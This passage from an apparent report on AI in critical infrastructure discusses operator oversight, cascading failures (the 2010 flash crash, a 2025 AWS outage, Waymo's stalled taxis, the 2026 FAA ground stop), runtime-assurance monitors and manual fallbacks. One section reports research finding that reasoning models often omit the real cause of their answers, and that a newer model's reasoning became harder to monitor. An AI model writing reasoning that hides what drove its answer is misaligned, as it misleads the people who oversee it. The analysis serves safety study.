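We expect dispatchers would gain more, because they can phone a power station or look out of the window. They would still need a confidence estimate that is low when the model is wrong. In the heatwave, the utility could have compared its five versions of the forecasting network. On day 2 they disagreed by up to 1,500 megawatts, which would have been a useful warning. But all five had learned from the same records, so on day 4 they might all have expected the storm that never came. Their agreement would then have made a dispatcher more confident in a forecast that was 1,600 megawatts too low.

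### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer or act. This seems to be a better kind of explanation, but it helps only if the words reflect what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument that left out the real cause.

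Those models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Agents also write long explanations faster than people can review them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of references, as a sign of accuracy. In another study, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. A dispatcher with a failing line is even less likely to read several pages of reasoning before approving a switching operation. An engineer investigating the operation the next day could read all of it and compare it with the record of what the agent did.

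### Showing the evidence instead

When a system explains its reasoning, operators have to judge its argument, whereas a display of the evidence can let them judge the situation directly. The height display that helped former air traffic workers deal with a dangerous recommendation showed them evidence without explaining why the program had made the recommendation.

Mumaw's list of what pilots should be able to see follows the same approach, mostly covering the automation's current state, targets and limits. On the MAX, it would have required a warning that the sensor data were doubtful, a sign that MCAS was moving the stabiliser and a reminder of how to stop it. We can't know whether these would have been enough, especially in a cockpit already full of alarms, but a pilot could take in each of them within seconds.

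Designers can show a learned system's current state as easily as any other system's, because ordinary software switches it on and off. They can often show its next action too, by making the program display each step before carrying it out. Showing the limits beyond which the system fails is much harder, because engineers may not know them.

### Machines nobody can explain

One view is that operators need to be able to predict a machine's behaviour and to stop it, and that explanations are at best a way of learning to predict it. People use lifts, car brakes and mobile phones every day without being able to explain them. Van Paassen and colleagues give this view some support, noting that computers control airliner engines so reliably that pilots could not make flying safer by taking over.

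A lift runs in a shaft that its owners keep clear and stops only at known floors, and an engine computer deals with a limited set of conditions that engineers can measure. But a grid's forecasting network has to deal with whatever the weather and the customers do, so its record in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to the next heatwave. Predictability is also easy to lose. Sarter and Woods received 54 reports of trouble entering data, mostly because the airline's aircraft were running three slightly different versions of the same software. A utility that retrained its network every month would likewise give its dispatchers a new version each time.

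The two Lion Air flights are the best evidence on whether operators need explanations. The captain of the first flight had never heard of MCAS, but he saved the aircraft because he saw the stabiliser moving when it shouldn't and had a switch that stopped it. However, because he didn't understand the fault, he reported only some of its symptoms, and the engineer worked on the wrong part. The same aircraft crashed the next morning, killing 189 people.

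Operators can sometimes control a failure without understanding it, but the people who must prevent the next one need an explanation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for human oversight that similarly separates people who correct individual outputs as they appear from those who look for patterns over weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. They argue that intervening requires both recognising the need to act and having the means to do so, and suggest that explanations and confidence estimates "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight. The experiments support this more for the people looking for patterns, who have time to compare an explanation with other evidence.

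For a utility, this means giving the dispatcher a plain display of what the program is doing, what it will do next and how to stop it. The detailed explanations should go to engineers who can study them after every odd result, including those a dispatcher corrected. The two groups also have to talk to each other, because engineers can miss a problem when a report is incomplete, as when the Lion Air captain's report left out the one detail that would have shown the engineers where to look.

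## Do AI failures spread further than other failures?

An engineer who studies an odd forecast the next day can correct the program before it does serious harm, as long as the fault doesn't spread overnight. Faults can spread when automated programs react to each other, when many services rely on one that fails, or when many machines need human help at the same moment. Each of these has caused a well-documented incident, but only one of those incidents involved learned systems. The others show how far faults already spread without AI, which is the baseline we need for judging what AI adds.

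### Programs that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what traders call the flash crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

Prices were already falling that day because of bad economic news from Europe. To protect its shares against further losses, an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis worth more than $4 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that are in effect bets on the S&P 500 share index. The firm could have had a person manage the sale, but it used a program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes.

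High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, absorbed much of the selling at first. But trading volume rose, and CNNMoney (2010) reports that the program responded by selling more. Its rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could take more contracts, but high volume can also mean traders are passing the same contracts among themselves.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose that all other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times within the minute, counting the original sale. The volume $V_t$ in minute $t$ is then

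$$V_t = 10{,}000 + 0.09\,k\,V_{t-1}.$$

Even with nothing broken, the program's selling rate depends on how many times each contract changes hands ($k$). If nobody resells the contracts ($k = 1$), volume settles at about 11,000 a minute, and the program sells about 1,000 of them. If each contract changes hands six times, volume settles at about 22,000 and the program sells almost 2,000 a minute, although the market has no more real buyers. If $k$ is above about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

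The main share indices had already lost over 4% that day. They then fell another 5–6% in a matter of minutes, according to the report's summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or even 15%. Traders who profit from price differences between markets carried the fall from futures to shares. Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

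The selling program followed a fixed rule that fits in one sentence, so an investigator could work out afterwards what it had contributed. Learned systems could form the same kind of loop without anyone having written the rule. If 50,000 households owned batteries, and a learned program in each had learned to save money by charging when the price of electricity dips, the first dip of the evening would switch on 50,000 chargers together. The developers might have tested the program on one house, where its demand was too small to move the price.

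### One service that many others need

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a fault in one piece of automation disabled or slowed many services for more than 14 hours in October 2025.

The fault was in the program that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use. Computers look up these addresses whenever they need to connect. One part of the program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three identical copies of another part, the Enactor, run independently in different places and put the lists into effect, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. Late on 19 October, two of the copies got in each other's way:

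1. The first Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, started to apply it and ran into unusual delays.
2. The second Enactor applied a much newer list and began to delete old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old list, although it was now the one in use.

This left the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region with no addresses. It also prevented any of the Enactors from applying another list, so people had to repair the records by hand. The engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

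Full recovery took almost 12 more hours because the failure had spread to another AWS program. This program must check in with each physical server every few minutes, and it needed the database to do so. When the database came back, so many servers were waiting that their check-ins expired before the program could complete them. The program put the expired check-ins back in the queue, so the queue stopped getting shorter. The engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program.

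By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new servers started without working connections. Equipment that depended on these servers sometimes failed a monitoring program's tests, and the program took it out of service, even though much of it was healthy. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off one of the automatic responses that was removing capacity.

AWS's account attributes all of this to ordinary software. It also supports Perrow's view that safeguards can cause accidents, because the collision required more than one Enactor. But if AWS had run only one, any breakdown in it would have stopped the updates. Running three presumably prevented many small outages, though prevented outages don't get reported.

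The damage also had limits. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although updates to those copies were delayed. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity one of its traffic-distributing services can remove at a time, which should prevent a mistaken health check from disabling too much equipment.

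Two neighbouring utilities might buy forecasting programs from different vendors and think of each other as a backup, without knowing that both vendors rent computers from the same AWS region. Thapa and colleagues count cloud providers, update channels, training data and the models themselves as parts of the AI supply chain. They warn that tampering with any part of it can expose otherwise unconnected organisations, and that a map of physical connections would not show these links.

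### A thousand cars and ten helpers

On 20 December 2025 a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area and told the cars to pull over.

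Waymo's account doesn't say how many cars stalled or how many people answered their requests for help, so this example uses invented numbers. A fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs two minutes of help every ten hours. That makes 2,000 minutes of work every 600 minutes, enough to occupy between three and four helpers. A cautious company employs ten. As long as the requests come at random, only about one in 400 has to wait, so judging by its records, the company seems to have more helpers than it needs.

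Then the power fails, and all 1,000 cars send requests for help within ten minutes. The company would need 200 helpers to keep up. Its ten helpers will take 200 minutes to clear the queue, and the last car will block the road for about three hours.

The cars may also request help again at the next dark junction. Suppose each car reaches a dark junction every five minutes and requests help at one in ten. It then sends a request every 50 minutes, and the fleet needs 40 helpers for as long as the power is off. If the cars request help at only one junction in 100, the fleet needs four helpers.

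As a remedy, Waymo is giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is much cheaper than keeping hundreds of people on standby, and the 7,000 crossings are some reason to think the cars can manage. But it also removes some human checks in unusual conditions. If the software is wrong about dark junctions, every car will be wrong in the same way, and fewer people will be watching.

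Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since a car that stops and requests remote help in uncertain situations is working as designed. The company seems to have misjudged how many cars would request help at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote help, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

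The stalled cars also blocked one another, so more remote helpers alone would not have fixed the jam. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that someone may have to free particular cars first, as in a sliding puzzle. This is difficult if the software and the helpers treat each car as a separate problem.

A control room could face the same shortage. If programs at 300 substations each pass problems they can't handle to the same two dispatchers, the arrangement may work well for years. But a storm would cause such problems across the substations all at once, when the dispatchers were already busy with the storm itself.

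### When the backup makes the same mistake

Companies usually protect themselves against a machine's failure by installing a second one. The second machine helps less if both can fail for the same reasons.

Take two controllers that each fail once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the controller has to act. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a software error or a bad sensor they share. With $p$ for the failure rate of one controller and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

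$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,$$

or about once in 10,000 demands. This is a hundred times as often as the company would expect if it overlooked the shared causes. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so a third controller with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would bring the rate down to about once in 90,000.

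By testing one controller at a time, the company can't learn what fraction of failures the two share, and testing them together takes a long time. Even after 10,000 demands, the company would have a 37% chance of having seen no joint failures.

Learned systems can make the shared fraction very large. Two controllers that run the same trained model will make the same mistake when they receive the same readings, so the second controller protects against a broken computer but not a bad decision. Models trained separately by different companies are safer, but they may have learned from much the same data, as the five versions of the forecasting network did in the invented heatwave.

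Accuracy scores don't show whether one model can check another. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, the second would repeat at most a tenth of the first one's errors, and the two would disagree on the rest, which would alert someone. But if the second gives the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, no disagreement would reveal those errors. A utility would have to count the errors the models share, preferably on its own records and on the days when the forecasts were worst.

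Having a model check its own output may provide no protection. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated acetone plant, adding a check by the same model did not reduce the number of stops overall. Fixed-rule checks did, though mainly in two of the five set-ups.

A human dispatcher supervising the AI can have the same weakness if everything he knows about the grid comes from the AI's own display. Suppose that in 70% of the AI's errors, the display shows the true state of the grid and only the recommendation is wrong. The dispatcher catches 90% of these. In the other 30%, the AI has misread the grid and the display shows the misreading. The recommendation then fits what he sees, so he catches none. Overall he catches 63% of errors, but an employer who had tested him only on errors of the first kind would expect 90%.

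An operator needs some evidence that doesn't pass through the AI, such as a separate meter or a telephone call to a substation. FirstEnergy's operators had such evidence in 2003, when a neighbouring utility phoned them, but they trusted their alarm system, which had raised no alarm.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The failure that grounded most flights across the United States in November 2026 is a useful comparison because it spread widely and officials found no link to AI.

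FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the cause of the ground stop to Congress on 1 December, as reported in Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says*. A technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, to replace an old copper connection with optical fibre. A first attempt in October had failed. On 13 November the router still did not configure itself properly, because the fibre line had a fault the technician didn't know about, and he forced the installation through. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line.

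Older equipment became unstable as it received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. At times the problem affected both the controllers' main lines and their backups, so this was also a common-cause failure. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and one in Texas where workers had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Flights resumed less than five hours after the problem began.

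The companies involved disagree about who was at fault, though neither their accounts nor Bedford's involves a learned system. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believes the device worked as the installer had configured it. Bedford called his explanation preliminary, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, and the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation the next day.

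People suspected AI because the FAA had extended an AI system called SMART to the whole country three days earlier. Air Space Intelligence, which also supplies National Grid, designed SMART to predict congestion and suggest other routes. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that both the company and senior officials denied any connection. They had an obvious interest in denying it, and did so within two days. But SMART only sends recommendations to a command centre. The router explains the failure without it, and blocking two sites ended the failure.

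The FAA had already installed the same kind of router successfully at least 68 times. By the 3/*n* rule, 68 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 4%, and they are even weaker evidence about a router on a faulty fibre line if none of the 68 had one. Bedford said he was surprised that one device in a remote place could do this. An engineer who had read every line of the router's software might have been surprised too, because the failure also required a faulty line, older equipment that could not cope with the flood, and a technician who kept going.

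The network failed almost nationwide, but the harm was mostly delay. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports that some radar and radio kept working and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Controllers could stop new departures because aircraft can wait at the gate. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. A fault that spreads through a power grid at the same speed does more harm, because operators can't delay demand for electricity the way controllers delay departures.

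### What AI adds to the connections

None of these four failures began with a wrong decision by a learned model. The market crash, the AWS outage and the ground stop came from ordinary software and people's decisions, and in San Francisco there were too few human helpers. These cases therefore neither support nor refute the claim that AI failures spread further than others. Investigators have had few chances to see an AI failure in infrastructure, because most of the AI that utilities describe still only gives advice.

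Many companies use the same few AI models, so the same fault can appear in many places at once without travelling between them. This is a stronger reason for concern than the incidents are. A network can carry a fault from one place to another whether or not AI is involved. Dividing a grid into sections that can disconnect from each other protects against a fault that travels, but not against a forecasting model that is wrong in every section on the same hot afternoon.

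Failures in fixed-rule software can also spread widely, since thousands of companies may run the same faulty program. But once engineers trace a fault to a written instruction, they can tell who else has it, which is harder with a learned model.

AI may also contribute to failures in systems that it doesn't run. It has become good at finding security flaws in old software, and engineers then hurry to repair those flaws before attackers can use them. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column written days after the ground stop, mentions a report that bank executives and intelligence officials had told lawmakers that such repairs contributed to some of that week's other outages. This claim is second-hand and lacks detail, so it is only a lead. The mechanism is plausible, because many companies may install the same repair in the same week, and if it contains a new fault, they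 all get that fault.

AI can also stop a fault from spreading. For example, a learned controller steadied a simulated grid after simple short circuits much faster than a fixed-rule controller did. Similarly, the power cut did not stop Waymo's cars at the 7,000 junctions they crossed with the traffic lights out. Such cases rarely get their own reports, because investigators write about the times when safeguards failed. To find out whether AI contains more faults than it spreads, a utility would have to record small disturbances that caused no further trouble as well as large ones, starting before it installed the AI.

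### Power for the AI that runs the power

AI also turns one-way dependence between systems into mutual dependence. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the data centres behind AI need electricity, water and telecommunications, so a grid that relies on AI also has to power it.

AWS had a small version of this problem. Some of the tools its engineers needed for the repair relied on the failed database, so they had to get those tools working first. Customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. The support system had moved to another region as designed, but a program that looked up account details returned invalid responses, which locked customers out. The designers had prepared only for the program not responding at all.

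The mutual dependence between a power grid and the AI that helps run it matters most after a blackout. Suppose a utility plans to restore power with the help of a program in a data centre 200 miles away. The data centre has enough backup fuel for eight hours, but the utility needs twelve to reconnect the data centre's part of the grid. The program will stop with four hours of work left, and the telephone network that links it to the control room may fail sooner.

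The loop can also start at the other end. Data centres switch to their own generators when the voltage dips. If a large group of them use the same setting, a brief dip could make them all disconnect from the grid within a second, leaving its power stations producing more electricity than was being used.

A utility can look for such loops before a blackout by listing everything its AI needs to run, then everything those things need, until the list ends or leads back to the utility's own grid. If it leads back, the dispatchers need to be able to restart the grid without the AI.

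## Can a working manual fallback be kept?

Switching off a grid's AI is easier than running the grid without it. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion column, distinguishes human override, the ability to switch the AI off, from operational fallback, the ability to keep the service running afterwards. A company has only the override if its operators no longer practise doing the job themselves or its procedures assume that the AI is always available.

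A fallback is whatever keeps the service running, or makes it safe, when the main automation fails or makes mistakes. A person or a simpler machine can take over, or the system can stop. Most infrastructure needs a combination of these, and the right combination depends mainly on how quickly problems develop and whether stopping is safe.

### Cars, reactors, hospitals and grids

| | Can it stop safely? | In the first seconds | After that |
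|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Usually | The car pulls over by itself | A person moves it if necessary |
| Nuclear reactor | Only partly, because the fuel keeps producing heat | Automatic shutdown and cooling | Operators keep the fuel cool |
| Hospital | No | Simple limits on devices such as drug pumps | Staff treat urgent patients and postpone the rest |
| Power grid | No | Relays and automatic schemes disconnect lines or customers | Dispatchers run a reduced service and restore the rest |

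A shutdown can be safe for the equipment and still harm the public. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The pipeline still worked, but the company shut down 5,500 miles of it, and cities ran short of petrol and jet fuel. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US president's scientific advisers, attributes the shutdown to fear and a poor understanding of how the whole system fitted together. If staff had known they could run the pipeline without the billing computers, they could have chosen to keep the fuel flowing.

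### How a simple controller takes over

Engineers can put a simple controller behind a complicated one and switch to it when necessary. They call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Boeing wrote sophisticated flight control software for the 777 and based the backup on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws can handle.

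In general, the switch works like this:

1. The main controller, which may be a learned system that nobody fully understands, proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates where the action would leave the system, and whether the simple controller could still make it safe from there.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the action and the simple controller takes over.

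The monitor only has to check that the system can still be returned to a safe state after an action. It doesn't have to work out whether the action is the best one, which may be impossible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the simple controller need not do everything the main one does. On a grid, it could ignore the cost of electricity and just keep the lines within their limits.

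The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

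Runtime assurance also helps when retraining makes earlier tests less informative. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without having to verify the monitor and the simple controller again. They add that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

Chemical plants have long used a similar arrangement, with separate safety systems that shut equipment down when the pressure or temperature gets too high. In Japan, a learned controller ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days with such systems as backup. Sharma and Pursiainen note that an international technical report on AI and functional safety also covers using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

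### Switching too late

The monitor has to recognise trouble while the simple controller can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Suppose a learned controller fills a town's water tank, and the simple controller can only close the inlet valve. The water rises at $r$ = 5 cm a minute, the monitor checks every $c$ = 2 minutes, the valve takes $s$ = 4 minutes to close, and the gauge may read up to $e$ = 5 cm too low. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes and nobody draws any water, the monitor must switch while the tank still has a margin of

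$$m = rc + \frac{rs}{2} + e = 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 \text{ cm}.$$

If the learned controller starts a second pump and the water rises twice as fast, the necessary margin becomes 45 cm. If the monitor is still set to 25 cm, the tank could overflow even though the monitor, the valve and the simple controller all worked as designed. Their designers had not expected the second pump. Any safety proof for such a system applies to a mathematical model, and it fails if the real equipment differs too much from that model.

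A better backup gives the main controller more freedom. With a valve that closes in one minute, the original margin falls from 25 cm to 17.5 cm, so the learned controller can use more of the tank. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mobile robots. The system has several backup controllers and switches to the one that suits the conditions, which enlarges the range in which the main controller may act. It stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

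Engineers can't always find a backup simple enough to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands to a group of F-16s, but the checks prevented collisions. This approach gives engineers more backups to choose from, but safety then depends on the checks.

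A backup also has to be independent of the failure, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different methods or sensors from the main system. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, a requirement FirstEnergy's backup server would not have met. The monitor needs good data as well, since a single bad sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

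Someone then has to decide when the main controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design it never does. Their design lets it resume control and trains it further to make it safer. This restores performance sooner, but on a grid it could put a faulty controller back in control during the same storm that caused its errors. A utility might prefer to limit the controller to giving advice until engineers know what went wrong.

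Runtime assurance works less well when the harm takes hours to appear. On the fourth day of the invented heatwave, the dispatcher ended up 400 megawatts short. A monitor on the lines would have detected the problem that afternoon, too late to start a power station that needs half a day to warm up. By then, the simple controller could only have cut off customers. To avoid that, the utility would have needed a second forecasting method and someone willing to act on it the evening before.

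### What a person needs to take over

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. A utility can test whether its dispatchers are in this position by switching the AI off and watching what happens.

| What the dispatcher needs | How to test it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Information that doesn't come from the AI | Switch off the AI's displays as well as its controls | Nobody can work out the state of the grid from meters and telephone calls |
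| Enough time | Measure how long it takes to get the grid stable by hand | A serious failure would spread sooner |
| Authority | Feed the AI bad data in a simulator and see who switches it off | The dispatcher waits for a manager's permission |
| Practice | Choose the crew at random and add a fault they haven't rehearsed | Only the oldest dispatchers cope |
| Enough colleagues | Continue through several shifts, including a night | The company runs out of rested people |

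Short drills can miss a staff shortage. Suppose a control room needs two dispatchers per shift with the AI and five without it, and the company employs 12. It could easily find five for a one-hour drill. But with 12-hour shifts, a real AI outage would require ten of the 12 every day, leaving only two with the day off. The company could keep this up for a few days but not for a month.

One successful drill doesn't prove much. A utility would need about 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that its crews succeed at least 90% of the time. Five crews that each ran one drill a month would reach that number in six months, but the drills would have to be as hard as a real failure.

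Drills on a live grid carry some risk. The utility could hold the first ones in mild weather and keep the AI running on a screen that only a supervisor can see. The supervisor could step in if the dispatchers missed something dangerous, and engineers could later compare the dispatchers' decisions with the AI's. Mail & Guardian suggests switching off only part of the AI, so that staff learn which decisions become slower and which operations they have to suspend. The utility would still need a simulator to practice for the worst days, because nobody should switch off a useful forecast in a real heatwave for a drill.

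### Whether practice works

The best evidence that regular practice preserves manual skill comes from airlines. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on an approach flown by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so other differences may have contributed. The result also qualifies Casner and colleagues' finding that hand-flying skills last well, because skills can decline while remaining adequate.

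Simulator training is less useful if pilots always know what is coming. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure during take-off. When the emergencies came in the same way as in training, the pilots responded well and similarly. When they came unexpectedly, the responses were worse and varied widely. A utility that announces a drill a week ahead may therefore be testing how well its dispatchers remember the procedure rather than how well they would handle an unexpected failure.

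Nuclear operators train regularly on simulators of their own plants, yet some of the crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment never worked out how to deal with the stuck valve. This shows that licensed crews can still fail at an unfamiliar problem, but not that their training was useless, because the experiment had no untrained crews for comparison.

Companies can also have operators do some of the work by hand every day. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with a task like the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency. Some volunteers monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of the faults it missed than volunteers who had never done the monitoring by hand. The experiment was short and doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a control room, but ten minutes of manual work is easy to try.

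Airlines taught crews how automation affects attention, made monitoring an active job for the pilot who wasn't flying, and trained pilots to switch the automation off when they had doubts. The US crash rate stayed about the same from 1983 to 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to half the fleet, then fell around the time these changes took hold. Better terrain warnings arrived in the same period, so training doesn't explain the whole drop.

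Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. In process control, nobody seems to have tested this for long enough to show whether it reduces accidents.

### The price of staying in practice

Manual operation brings back the ordinary mistakes that automation prevents. By Waymo's figures, human drivers cause injury crashes more than five times as often per mile as its cars are involved in them. If people drove 2% of its miles to stay in practice, its injury crashes would rise by about 9%. Because the cars can usually stop by themselves, the practice would not be worth the extra crashes.

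The calculation is closer for a plant that can't stop. The invented Plant B has one failure a year and a 60% recovery rate. If its operators run it by hand for 2% of the year, or about 175 hours, and cause one extra harmful event per 1,000 hours, they add about 0.18 events a year. The practice then reduces harmful events overall only if it raises their recovery rate from 60% to at least 78%.

This treats all harmful events as equally bad. If a failed recovery does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the recovery rate needs to rise by less than two percentage points to justify manual practice. Manual practice therefore makes most sense where ordinary mistakes are small and a failed recovery is disastrous, as on a grid. Simulators are better where ordinary mistakes kill people, even though they leave out some of what can go wrong.

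Staff are the other large expense. RAND accepts that a reserve of trained workers is inefficient and compares it to a backup generator, which seems useless until it is needed. It argues that governments have to coordinate the reserve because markets are good at cutting costs but poor at preserving capacity for emergencies. Regulated utilities can often pass the cost on to customers, but the regulator has to defend higher bills for workers who do nothing visible in a year without emergencies.

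### When no manual mode exists

Some tasks can't have a manual fallback. A protective relay has to open a line in a fraction of a second, which no amount of training would let a person do. A room of dispatchers couldn't take over from a program that coordinates a million household batteries either. Sharma and Pursiainen accept automation without people for such tasks if it has safety limits and its own fallback.

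The case for accepting this is that an unrealistic manual fallback may be worse than none. A company may leave out a simple automatic controller because its emergency plan relies on a person to take over. Money spent on drills for an impossible task would also do more good elsewhere. Even Bainbridge wanted automatic responses to failures this fast.

The case against relying on automatic fallbacks is that they handle only situations their designers thought of and can make others worse, as the relays did in 2003. An attacker who gets into the main controller may also reach the backup. After a complete blackout, someone may have to restart the grid without AI, and if nobody has learned how, an outage that should last hours could last weeks.

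It seems reasonable to accept the loss of manual control over tasks that take seconds, but not over the slower tasks of rationing and restoring power. People can take over these slower tasks if the automatic fallback keeps the grid stable long enough. They don't have to run the grid as well as the AI did. PCAST defines resilience as the ability to keep running after losing some functions, even below peak performance. Without a good forecast, dispatchers could keep more power in reserve and delay maintenance, which would cost more but maintain the power supply.

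People may be unable to run some future grids manually, even at a reduced level of service, because those grids will have too many small generators and batteries for people to coordinate. A utility should find this out before building, while it can still divide the grid into parts that people could run separately.

### What the rules demand

Most current rules require some form of human control, but few make companies prove that the service can run without the AI.

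| Rule or advice | Binding? | What it asks for | Proof that the fallback works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, but not yet in force for high-risk AI | People able to oversee, override and stop the AI | No |
| US and allied guidance on AI in operational technology, December 2025 | No | Human oversight and safe ways for the AI to fail | No |
| US airline training rules | Yes | Hand-flying practice in a simulator | Yes, for individual pilots |
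| North American grid reliability standards | Yes | A backup for a lost control centre | Yes, every year, but not with the AI off |
| PCAST | No | Minimum levels of service and stress tests | Recommended |

The European Union's AI Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and bring them to a safe halt. Overseers must also have the necessary competence, training and authority. But these requirements don't ensure that anyone can run the service once the AI has halted. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. A program that only forecasts demand may not count as a safety component, even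 if dispatchers can't manage without it.

Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries issued the December 2025 guidance on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They ask companies to keep people responsible, plan for AI failures and include AI in their emergency procedures. A company could use the guidance to design the drills described above, but it doesn't have to follow it.

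US airline pilots must practise flying by hand in a simulator, including arrivals, departures and flight with unreliable airspeed readings like those on Air France 447. They must show that they can do this, but the training focuses more on handling the aircraft than on the thinking skills that fade faster.

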